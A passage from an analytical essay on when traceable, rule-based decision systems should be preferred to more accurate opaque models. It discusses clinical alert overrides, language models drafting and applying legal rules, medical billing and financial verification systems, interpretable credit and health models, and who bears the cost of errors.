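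Frequent overrides weaken accountability. If a doctor dismisses an alert and the patient comes to harm, the log will show that the system alerted her but may not show that she had dismissed forty irrelevant alerts that day. Investigators who see only the one entry will tend to blame her instead of the people who maintain the alerts, so they also need to know how often that alert is overridden and how many others she received.

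Faults can cause sudden floods of alerts. After a software upgrade at Brigham and Women's, the system produced about 1.24 million alerts when Wright and colleagues would have expected 381,000. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy included suggestions for a mammogram and a cholesterol test. Users reported this immediately. In another case, a drug classification service stopped recognising aspirin and similar drugs, so the system recommended these drugs for heart patients already taking them. Users complained almost at once, but staff needed several weeks to find the cause. A trace showing the source of the fact "no antiplatelet drug" would have pointed them to the classification service.

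Override rates can help hospitals find broken rules as well as annoying ones. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* analysed 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites, based partly on overrides and firing rates. A sudden rise in overrides may mean that a rule has broken, while a steady rate of 95% may mean that it was never much use.

Removing alerts because there are too many can create the gaps that TD Bank had. According to the Department of Justice, the bank made few changes to its scenarios, and almost all of them intentionally reduced the number of alerts to lower the cost of reviewing them. Before a hospital retires an alert, a clinician should therefore check which of the past year's patients would have lost a warning they needed.

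## Can language models be combined with rules without losing the trace?

Someone has to write rules and keep them up to date, and a rule can't read a payslip. Language models can help with both, so many designers now let rules decide a case and give a model some of the work around them. At the nurse's lender, a model could do three different jobs:

- It could draft rule 12 from the lender's written credit policy, for the credit manager to approve. The trace would run from the rule to the refusal, but wouldn't show how the policy became the rule.
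- It could extract facts, for instance by reading the payroll file and recording an income of €2,000 for rule 12 to test. The untraceable step would then lie between the document and the fact.
- It could explain a finished decision by turning the trace into a letter. The untraceable step would lie between the trace and the letter.

A mistake in drafting a rule affects everyone the rule covers, but people can inspect the rule before using it. When the model extracts facts from documents, a mistake may affect only one applicant, but the model can make a new one with every document. If a decision needs five facts and the model reads each correctly 98% of the time, about 10% of decisions will rest on at least one misread fact (assuming the errors are independent). A mistake in the letter doesn't change the decision, but it may lead the nurse to dispute the wrong thing.

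### From legislation to program

People were writing legislation as computer rules long before language models could help. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a programming language built on facts and if-then rules. It had 150 rules, according to *JusticeBot* (2023), a paper on legal tools for laypeople. Later projects include OpenFisca, which encodes tax and benefit rules, and Catala, a programming language for legislation.

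*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) describes a project in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on key terms. Anyone who drafts a rule has to interpret the law, but a human drafter can at least be asked about her choices.

Models have drafted such rules with mixed success. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on rules from a Dutch government website where people check whether they need an environmental permit. The model drafted each set of rules from the legal text and a list of the required inputs and outputs. Graus then ran the drafts and the official versions on 13,080 combinations of inputs. On average, a draft agreed with the official version on 51–53% of them.

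This probably understates what models can do now. GPT-5.1 is an older model, Graus switched off its step-by-step reasoning, and the test gave rare combinations the same weight as common ones. When Graus took the best of five attempts for each of the 58 sets of rules, 19 matched the official version completely.

More importantly for approval, a draft's structural similarity to the official version was a poor guide to whether it made the same decisions. One draft about wind turbine noise scored 0.85 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 but gave the same decision as the official version on only 30% of inputs. Another, about alarm systems, scored only 0.37 but gave the same decision on every input. An official who approved drafts because they resembled the existing rules could have approved one that often made different decisions.

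Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compared models' drafts with each other instead. Nine models each turned ten provisions of EU law into logical conditions, and a solver searched for combinations of facts on which two drafts disagreed. Among pairs of drafts with enough concepts in common to compare, only about half were logically equivalent, and pairs that shared more concepts didn't disagree any less.

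One disagreement concerned the AI Act's ban on systems that infer a person's race from biometric data. The ban has an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models' drafts applied the exception to any police use, while four others also required the police to have acquired the data lawfully. Commentators on the Act disagree about it too. A trace from any of these drafts would cite Article 5 and look authoritative, but it wouldn't show that half the drafts led to the opposite answer.

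### Nested "unless" rules

Since drafting is so error-prone, a lender might prefer to skip it and let a model apply the written policy directly. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this on rules with nested exceptions. In an invented law on spacecraft crews, a pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but not for orbital missions (C). Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless (D). An applicant therefore meets the requirement if

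A or (B and not C) or D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but meets D, so she qualifies. A rule engine gets this right every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected her in all three of its initial runs.

The full test had 225 scenarios, covering two British immigration requirements, the spacecraft law and an insurance policy. The leading models made no mistakes on the immigration questions, which had alternatives but no deep nesting. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten times, and the model was wrong in all 70 trials. When they changed the prompt to warn about exceptions, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model also wrongly approved 20 applicants.

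Most of these failures disappeared in April, when Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 right with the same prompt and under the same model name. GPT-5.4 went from getting 56 of 58 insurance scenarios right to a perfect score on a larger set, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct spacecraft scenarios to 60. Nobody had announced new versions, so a lender that had tested one of these models in March would have been using something different in April without knowing it.

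Aethis's rule engine scored 225 out of 225, but a high score was almost guaranteed because an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the same formal rules the engine was running. All three authors work for Aethis. The test also doesn't show how well language models draft rules, because no language model wrote the rules it used.

A fairer test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks. Aethis's software drafted a rule for each of nine tasks, Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each case, and the engine applied the rule. This combination got 900 cases right, compared with 871 for Sonnet 4.6 alone and 879 for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. GPT-5.4 alone got 595, largely because of the prompt. On one task, removing the worked examples from the prompt raised its score from 83 to 143 out of 154.

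The authors chose three of the tasks because they suited the engine, and had seen the cases while refining their rules. The combination beat Sonnet 4.6 by 29 cases, 21 of them from these three tasks, and Opus 4.7 by 21 cases, 8 of them from these three. On the other six tasks, which the authors picked at random, the advantage over either Claude model could be due to chance. Those six mostly required classifying a single clause, which left little for the engine to do except pass on Sonnet's reading. The combination made 46 of its 49 errors on them.

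I think the case for the engine now depends more on stability than on accuracy. The best models had caught up with the engine on the original scenarios by April, and GPT-5.4 matched it on 20 harder ones when set to reason before answering. A compiled rule, unlike a model, won't change between March and April. But the decision is only that stable if the facts arrive as structured data. When a model extracts them, as in the LegalBench test, an unannounced update to the model can still change the decision.

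### Rule checks and quotations in medical billing

Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, tried to make the extraction step easier to inspect. Their system checks whether a doctor's notes and an invented fee catalogue support a bill. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the version of the catalogue in force on the treatment date. If there isn't exactly one, it stops and marks the bill "not evaluable".
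2. Ordinary code checks that each billing code exists, that the total quantity is within the maximum, and that no two codes exclude each other.
3. For each item with a rule, a language model judges whether the notes support it, contradict it or lack a required detail. For either of the first two verdicts, the model must quote the notes.
4. The code searches the notes for the quotation. If no quoted passage appears word for word, the system sets the verdict aside and marks the item incomplete.
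5. The most serious finding decides the outcome. A broken rule or a contradiction means "not supported". Failing that, an unknown code or an incomplete item means "not evaluable", and a missing detail means "insufficient documentation". The system approves a bill only if none of these applies.

Suppose a doctor bills one wound dressing on one line and two on another, but the maximum is two. The second step adds up the quantities and finds the violation without a model's judgment. If the model fails to respond about an item, the system abstains instead of assuming the item is fine.

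Hölter and colleagues compared this system with giving the same model the notes and the whole catalogue in one prompt. They used four fairly small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. A false acceptance is a bill that the system wrongly approved.

| Model | Correct of 36, model alone | Correct of 36, with rules | False acceptances, model alone | False acceptances, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
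| medgemma:27b | 19 | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| gemma4:31b | 35 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| qwen3:14b | 32 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| qwen3:4b | 32 | 28 | 0 | 1 |

The rules helped the weakest model most, especially by preventing false acceptances, but made the best model clearly worse. The test was small, though, with each model run once on 36 synthetic cases that a language model drafted and two of the authors edited.

The quotation requirement can overturn correct verdicts, as one of gemma4's errors shows. The bill included an examination, although the notes explicitly recorded that none had taken place. The model correctly reported a contradiction but gave no quotation, so the outcome became "not evaluable" instead of "not supported". Across all four models and two versions of the system, the requirement overturned 21 verdicts, 19 of which had been correct.

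The records are still useful when the outcome is wrong, because a reviewer can see that the model reached the right verdict and that the missing quotation changed the result. In another case, qwen3:14b working alone found that a billing code wasn't in the catalogue but approved the bill anyway. The rule-based version couldn't make that mistake, because it derives the outcome from the individual findings.

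### VerifiQuant and the plausible wrong number

*VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) applies a similar design to financial calculations, with more emphasis on deciding whether to answer at all. It stores each formula in a "contract" that lists the required inputs, their permitted ranges, any conventions that could be ambiguous, and the code for the calculation. The contract for a loan, for example, rejects an annual interest rate of 1.0 or more, which catches 6% entered as 6 instead of 0.06. A language model chooses the contract, copies the numbers from the question and judges whether an ambiguity remains, while ordinary code handles the other steps.

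To test it, Ko and colleagues altered questions so that they no longer had a single valid answer, for instance by removing an input. They compared three systems built on the same model, all with access to the same contracts. The first wrote its own program for each question and gave a number for 48.8% of the altered questions. The second did the same with a list of checks added to its prompt, and gave a number for 27.5%. VerifiQuant gave a number for 10.4%. In one altered question, a false earlier price made a share appear to gain 6,500% in a week. The other two systems reported the gain, while VerifiQuant stopped because the contract flags any change above 200%.

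Running the checks as code doesn't seem to have made VerifiQuant safer. A version in which the model read the same contracts step by step and judged every check itself gave a number for only 8.8% of the traps. The code did add a record that replays exactly, and it allowed more of the ordinary questions to be answered (84.0% against 74.8%), mainly because programs that the model wrote often failed to run.

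VerifiQuant's caution reduces the number of questions it answers correctly. On 250 ordinary questions, it was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the system that wrote its own programs without the list of checks. On a separate set of 80 questions, it answered only 7 of the 34 that finance-trained reviewers considered answerable, mostly because its library had no suitable contract or it failed to find one.

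Ko and colleagues also admit that the system accepts a wrong value if it lies within the permitted range. The system checks that a number is plausible but not that it came from the right place in the document. If a model processing a payslip records €2,000 instead of €3,000, no reasonable range would exclude the error, because both are ordinary monthly incomes.

Replaying the stored record would only repeat this error. Starting again from the original question might reveal it, but the result might also change by chance. Two identical runs of VerifiQuant gave different diagnoses for 10 of the 80 traps.

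The contracts can be wrong too. A language model drafted all 250, and nobody adjusted them by hand for the experiments. Automatic audits caught three that returned a series instead of a single number. But another contract made the number of units optional and defaulted to zero, although the question it was written for can't be answered without that number.

### Putting a finished trace into words

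A language model that only explains a decision can't change it, which makes this the safest of the three jobs, but the explanation can still contain made-up details. *Beyond LLM Wrappers* (Kumar GS and Tanniru, 2026) describes a system for company finance departments in which an optimisation program makes decisions, such as which suppliers to pay first, and a language model explains them. The system then checks the explanation against the program's output and the company's records.

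They report that about 7–9% of outputs from an earlier single-model design contained invented content, such as nonexistent invoices or discounts, and that this fell to less than 1% after they added the records and checks. Both authors work for the company that sells the system. They also had no control group, so other improvements over the 11 months may account for part of the drop.

A program can check names and figures fairly easily, for example by confirming that the nurse's letter cites rule 12, a ratio of 45% and a limit of 40%. Checking what the letter implies is harder. If it adds that she should "build a longer employment history", every figure may be right even though the advice has nothing to do with the refusal. MYCIN avoided this problem by translating its rules with fixed templates, and a template would be enough for a decision as simple as the nurse's. A language model is more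 useful for condensing 300 rule firings, but that also involves choosing what to leave out. The lender should keep the trace alongside the letter in case anyone disputes it.

Wording can also mislead the people who approve rules. Vernie and Grabmair had a model turn disagreements between drafts into short stories for lawyers to judge, but they didn't test whether each story matched the logic behind it. If a story omits a condition, a lawyer may correctly judge a different case from the one on which the drafts disagree.

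### Checking a misread fact or a misdrafted rule

Suppose the nurse's trace shows that the system refused her under rule 12 because her recorded income was €2,000. The payroll file may be wrong, or the model may have misread it. Or the policy may have specified normal income, while the model drafted a rule that tests last month's income. The trace would look the same in all three cases, and every entry would accurately describe what the system did.

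Storing a quotation with each extracted fact helps to separate these causes. If the trace includes the words "net pay March: €2,000" and the page they came from, a loan officer can compare them with the file in seconds. However, requiring a quotation means the system will discard some correct readings, as it did in the billing study. A quotation can also be genuine but irrelevant. Hölter and colleagues note that their check only tests for matching text, so even a single letter from the notes would pass. A payslip may contain both figures, and an exact quotation of the wrong one shows only that the model didn't make it up.

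For drafted rules, the main safeguard is approval by someone who understands both the policy and the rule. *Logical English for Law* (Kowalski, Dávila and colleagues, 2023) describes a restricted form of English that a computer can run, which makes approval easier because a lawyer doesn't have to read Prolog. But a readable rule can still be wrong, and an approver who sees a fluent draft may be as prone to automation bias as a radiologist who sees a suggested diagnosis. It would help to show her the cases on which several drafts disagree, as Vernie and Grabmair do, because she would then have to make a decision instead of just approving a draft. This takes expert time and can't reveal a mistake that all the drafts share. In Vernie and Grabmair's study, for example, two models made the same error about when a contract term counts as individually negotiated.

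Version control has to cover the language model and the law as well as the rules. A lender that uses a model for extraction should store the model's name, the date, the prompt, the source document and the extracted values, because it may not be able to run the same model again. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.3 while Simpson and colleagues were still revising their paper, so they could not repeat that part of their test. Bae needed 39 versions of one act and 45 of the decree under it to decide whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized in past years. Some of the most important provisions were in transitional clauses attached to amendments, not in the main text.

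Test cases can catch errors that an approver overlooks. Simpson and colleagues require a new set of rules to pass cases written by experts, and they rerun old cases after every change. If the set of rules is small, a tester can try every combination of inputs, since ten yes-or-no inputs have only 1,024. Twenty inputs have more than a million, and someone would still have to work out the right answer for each combination.

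The person who writes the answers may also share the drafter's misunderstanding. Bae addresses this by comparing rules with records that the drafter didn't produce, in this case 10,901 statements in which listed Korean companies disclosed their status. A version of his own rules that left out a transitional clause agreed with 83–86% of the statements for 2015–2017. Adding the clause, and a provision that companies could use a grace period only once, raised agreement to 89–90%. The records also matched his reading of a disputed sentence in 130 of the 189 cases where the choice of reading mattered. He then tested rules drafted by four language models. For three of them, his method for finding the relevant provisions appeared to help less when he compared the rules with the records than when he compared them with his own reading.

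Such records are rare, and they show what people did rather than what the law required. Companies can misreport their status, and officials can apply an unlawful rule for years. If a model had drafted Robodebt's averaging rule, comparing the draft with the agency's decisions from that period would have wrongly suggested that it was correct.

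## When should traceability outweigh accuracy?

Handwritten rules can only contain patterns that somebody has thought of, but a learned model can find others in past data. Some learned models are also readable, so a lender that insists on traceable decisions may not have to accept more mistakes.

### Models that are learned but readable

Some of these models are scorecards, like the one that gave a credit applicant 45 points. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents scorecards that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. In a version with 15 variables, being over 80 adds 13 points, being on a ventilator adds 9, and a total of 67 means a 50% risk. An algorithm chose the variables, cut-offs and points, though the scorecard looks like something a committee of doctors might have written.

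A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first match decides the case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows one with three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The algorithm behind it, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

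share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input:

score = baseline + f₁(income) + f₂(time in job) + …

The first curve shows a reviewer how much the nurse's recorded income of €2,000 contributed to her score. The model itself adds up these contributions, so no separate program has to estimate them afterward. The model can also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a reviewer can view as a coloured grid. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a popular version from Microsoft Research called the Explainable Boosting Machine.

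Opaque credit models are often boosted trees, such as XGBoost. They combine many decision trees, each of which may use several inputs, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that this makes it hard to tell what any one input contributed.

Nobody writes the points or curves of a readable model, but a credit manager can examine and approve them as he approved rule 12, so a refusal can be just as traceable. He still needs a reason to believe that each curve is right, because a readable model can learn something dangerous, as the best-known example did.

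### The model that learned asthma was protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could identify which pneumonia patients needed to be in hospital. The project used logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a fixed weight, even though neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

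The reason was a rule, learned from the data by another program, that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they did better than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

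The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, a network might have learned to predict lower risk for them. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but in that model the researchers could see the weight and change it.

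Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. This model also learned that asthma lowered the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. An expert can delete or redraw the curve the model learned for any of these factors. Being readable did not make the model less accurate. The additive model with pairwise terms had an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than boosted trees (0.849), random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the additive method also matched the best of the old neural networks.

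Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers because they want to know how patients will do under the usual care, and asthma patients do well under it. The same model needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide on treatment.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that if the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of earlier offences, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In Broward County, Florida, her three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

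This comparison shows that three rules can match a commercial product, but not that they can match the best learned model. Experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin says it would be interpretable if the company published it.

Her experience with New York's electrical grid is more persuasive. When she worked on predicting failures there, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and fix problems in the data.

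Recent credit studies show a larger gap, at least for logistic regression. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, did best on average, with an AUC of 0.764. CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, was the best conventional method, with 0.750. A further test on six of the larger datasets included logistic regression, which did clearly worse than both. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) found a similar gap on Taiwanese credit-card data.

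| Data | Readable model | AUC | Opaque model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Taiwanese card defaults | Logistic regression | 0.719 | Boosted trees | 0.775 |
| Six loan datasets, 15% defaulting | Logistic regression | 0.716 | TabPFN-3 | 0.783 |

The loan benchmark didn't test additive models or rule lists, so it may overstate what a lender would lose by choosing the best readable model. When the researchers removed defaults until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, logistic regression scored slightly higher than CatBoost (0.689 against 0.683), though lower than TabPFN-3 (0.718). Logistic regression also underestimated default rates by only 0.08 percentage points on average, while TabPFN-3 underestimated them in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 points. A lender can correct such a bias afterward only if it knows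 about it.

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks once had an advantage on larger datasets, but it faded, and by 2015 it was no longer statistically significant on one common measure. The review stops in November 2024 and counts a network as large if it has 150 or more parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It also leaves out boosted trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted trees generally beat neural networks on tabular data, and that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs.

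Zhu and colleagues tested their scorecards on patients from other hospitals. A scorecard with 40 variables had an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.873 for APACHE IVa, an established score that needs 142 variables. Random forests did best on the original data, but they used about a million parameters, while the scorecards used at most 82.

Using a readable model reduces accuracy on some data but makes little or no difference on other data, and nobody can tell which without trying. The nurse's lender should fit an additive model before deciding that it needs an opaque one. If the opaque model is still more accurate, the lender has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability.

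### A test that counts corrections

A mistake does less harm if somebody corrects it in time. Let e be a system's error rate and c the share of its errors that people correct before they do serious harm. A traceable system (1) leaves fewer errors than an opaque one (2) if

e₁(1 − c₁) < e₂(1 − c₂)

The following numbers are illustrative.

| | Traceable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
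| Errors | 600 (6%) | 500 (5%) |
| Share corrected in time | 50% | 10% |
| Errors left | 300 | 450 |

The traceable system makes 100 more errors than the opaque one but leaves 150 fewer uncorrected. At these correction rates, it is better as long as its error rate stays below 9%. At 9%, correcting half its errors would leave 4.5% of decisions wrong, the same as the opaque system. If its error rate stays at 6%, it is better as long as more than a quarter of its errors are corrected. If nobody can correct errors in time, the opaque system is better, with 500 errors against 600.

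The lender can't calculate e from a difference in AUC, because the number of errors also depends on where it sets the pass mark. c depends on much more than the trace. If 80% of wrongly refused applicants suspect a mistake, half of those appeal, and three-quarters of the appeals succeed in time, c is only 30% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75). MiDAS's fraud findings were based on checkable facts, but many of the people accused never saw the questionnaire, so most of the errors went uncorrected for a long time.

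The test leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Errors that nobody contests.** People who get a loan by mistake rarely complain. Suppose half the errors of each system are wrong approvals, which nobody corrects, and the correction rates apply only to wrong refusals. The traceable system then leaves 450 errors and the opaque one 475, so most of its lead disappears.
- **Corrections that are wrong.** Reviewers also make mistakes. If they overturn 1% of the traceable system's 9,400 correct decisions, they add 94 errors.
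- **Unequal harms.** A missed tumour is usually far worse than an unnecessary second scan, so a system with more errors in total can do less damage.
- **Repair.** If unpaid leave causes 60 of the 600 errors each year, the lender can find the cause through the nurse's trace and prevent about 60 errors the next year. The test counts only the correction of her case.

The test also treats reasons only as a way to fix mistakes. Some people think applicants are owed reasons even when these don't help fix a mistake. Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), cites the view that authorities who give no reasons treat people as objects rather than citizens. She thinks this applies less strongly to private lenders than to governments, though US credit law requires lenders to give reasons too. Someone who holds this view could prefer the traceable system even if it left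 500 errors and the opaque one left 450.

### Four kinds of decision

**Eligibility for a benefit or loan.** For a benefit, the law defines the right answer. A model trained on officials' past decisions can only approximate the law and may copy their mistakes. Rules that follow the legislation closely should therefore be more accurate as well as more traceable, provided the facts are right. The applicant usually knows those facts, and the agency can pay her later if it was wrong, so c can be high.

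A loan decision is different because no law determines who will repay, so the lender has to predict it. A learned model may do this better than a manager with a hunch about 40%. But the applicant knows her own income and has some time to dispute the decision, so a scorecard or an additive model seems the best choice unless it is much less accurate.

For drug-interaction checks, pharmacologists can write down the known dangers, such as digoxin with low potassium, and a pharmacist can check the patient's potassium level in minutes. The traceable rule has a clear advantage if she sees the order before the patient gets the drug. In an emergency she may not have time to check, and then only the error rate matters.

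A written list will also miss dangers that depend on a combination of factors, such as eight drugs and poor kidney function. A hospital could let a learned model add warnings for such patients but not remove the warnings that the rules produce. However, this would give clinicians more alerts, and they already override a large share of the ones they get.

Accuracy should generally outweigh traceability in reading medical scans. Nobody can write a pixel-by-pixel rule that tells a tumour from a harmless shadow. If a readable system got 15% of scans wrong and an opaque one got 5% wrong, with a tenth of the opaque system's errors corrected, more than 70% of the readable system's errors would have to be corrected for it to leave fewer mistakes. That is unlikely, because a radiologist finds mistakes by looking at the scan, which she can do with either system.

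But the accuracy has to be genuine. Rudin describes a neural network that used the word "portable" on x-rays, which refers to the x-ray machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict illness in one hospital and fail in another. Rudin believes an interpretable model would have exposed the problem. She also thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Whether or not a model is interpretable, a hospital can test it on images from elsewhere before buying it.

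**Fraud detection.** A bank has to decide within seconds whether to stop a card payment, and fraudsters keep changing their methods. An opaque score is acceptable for stopping a payment if the customer can release it by confirming it on her phone, since that corrects the error in a minute without any explanation. But the bank shouldn't close her account or accuse her of a crime on the basis of the score. It should use the score to choose which cases to investigate, and then require evidence that she can see and answer.

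### Who bears the errors?

In each of these cases, it matters whether the person harmed by a mistake also benefits from the system's accuracy. A patient benefits if the hospital reads her scan more accurately. A lender keeps most of the profit from a better model, while an applicant it wrongly refuses is harmed. Rudin points out that a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in the data behind a risk score, while the company that sold the score to the court loses nothing. If a form has 130 factors and each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

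Opacity can also fall unevenly. Kanziga and colleagues studied a hybrid that starts with logistic regression and adds a correction from boosted trees. On the Taiwanese data it was as accurate as boosted trees alone. They measured the readable share of each prediction as

ρ = p ÷ (p + size of the correction)

where p is the prediction from logistic regression, and they called a prediction opaque if ρ was below 0.7. On survey data from four East African countries, rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get an opaque prediction. For people with at most primary education, the gap was 32 points compared with those who had more schooling. There was practically no difference between men and women.

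These data record bank account ownership rather than loan repayment. Part of the gap may also come from the formula. A correction of 0.05 gives ρ = 0.94 if p is 0.80, but 0.67 if p is 0.10, so groups that rarely have accounts will tend to have less readable predictions. Still, a lender that uses a hybrid should check for this gap, because the applicants with the least education, who may have the most trouble disputing a refusal, would get the weakest explanations.

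### Do known rules invite gaming?

Lenders and banks sometimes defend keeping their rules secret by saying that people would cheat if they knew them. Rudin replies that if people can cheat a system, its designers probably measured the wrong thing. An applicant who pays off her debts to get under a 40% limit has become a safer borrower, so the lender benefits from her knowing the limit.

Rudin's reply works for facts that people can change only by really improving, but not for a rule that flags cash deposits above $10,000. A criminal who knows that rule will deposit $9,900 instead, which makes him no more honest. Rudin offers an argument rather than data, and the amount of gaming will vary a lot between applications.

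A rule can be traceable without being public, however. The bank can show its deposit rule to examiners and courts and keep it from customers. The case for publication is much stronger for loans and benefits, where people need to know the standard to meet it or dispute it. Fraudsters can also game an opaque model by trying small payments until they learn what gets through.

### The case for tested performance

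Many people think this gives explanation too much weight, especially in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. If a well-tested model finds more cancers than a readable one, using the readable one means patients will die for an explanation most of them would never have asked for. The explanation may not help the doctor either, since there is little experimental evidence that explanations make people better at rejecting bad advice.

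The argument also applies outside medicine. Strandburg cites a study estimating that machine learning could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 42% without increasing crime. She cites another in which automated mortgage underwriting predicted defaults better than people did and approved more applicants from underserved groups. Someone who would be free, or own a house, under the more accurate system has a strong complaint against anyone who rejects it because its decisions can't be explained.

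I find this convincing as a case against a general preference for rules, but the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Both of Strandburg's studies compare algorithms with human decisions, not opaque algorithms with readable ones, so a readable scorecard might achieve much of the same gain.

The comparison with aspirin also assumes that models are tested the way drugs are. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. An AUC only measures how well a model predicts what happened to past patients, who were treated without it. The pneumonia networks did very well on that measure, partly because of the asthma pattern. A trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions might have revealed the problem, but only through harm to asthma patients, whereas people reading Caruana and colleagues' model could find it without a trial.

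Performance should therefore outweigh traceability where there is good evidence from actual use, including in the places and patient groups where the hospital will use the model. Most AUC comparisons can't meet that standard. A readable model still depends on someone recognising a bad curve. An expert who doesn't know how hospitals treat asthma might leave the asthma curve alone, and an overconfident one might delete a correct curve.

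### Explanations for the people who run the system

Debates about explanation usually concern the applicant or the patient. Strandburg points out that large organisations divide up their decisions, so their own staff also need explanations from one another. At the nurse's lender, the board sets the goals, the credit manager turns them into criteria, and Brandt applies them to each applicant.

The manager needs to foresee cases that the criteria will handle badly. He can read rule 12 and ask what happens to someone on unpaid leave. He can examine an opaque model's training data, inputs and test results, but he can't read its logic to look for gaps. Strandburg mentions a model that worked well until someone tried other photographs, because it distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Nearly all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow.

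Brandt needs to know what the score already includes. Strandburg points out that a court can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit without knowing the reason for it, but a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence can't do so sensibly without knowing the basis for the recommendation. Judges face this problem with COMPAS, which doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know that. If Brandt can't tell whether the score reflects time off work, she may count it twice or not at all.

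Strandburg answers the common retort that people are black boxes too by saying that this is why the law requires officials to give reasons. Having to write them makes an official check her own argument and gives others something to criticise, even though nobody expects the reasons to be an accurate report of her thinking.

Strandburg would allow opaque models. She fears that if the law demanded a complete explanation of every tool, agencies and courts would decide that the duty didn't apply to these models at all. She would instead require organisations to explain everything they can, including which criteria the tool assesses, what outcome it predicts, which inputs it uses, and how staff should combine its output with other information. They should also keep records of the training data and the tests. The lender could do all of this for its sixty-input model, but it still couldn't say why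 the nurse scored 0.31.

Rudin goes further and suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. This looks easier to enforce, because a regulator wouldn't have to decide when two models are equally good. It would also give the public an estimate of e₁ and e₂. The lender could estimate c₁ and c₂ by planting known errors, as in the test of Brandt, and following them through to appeal.
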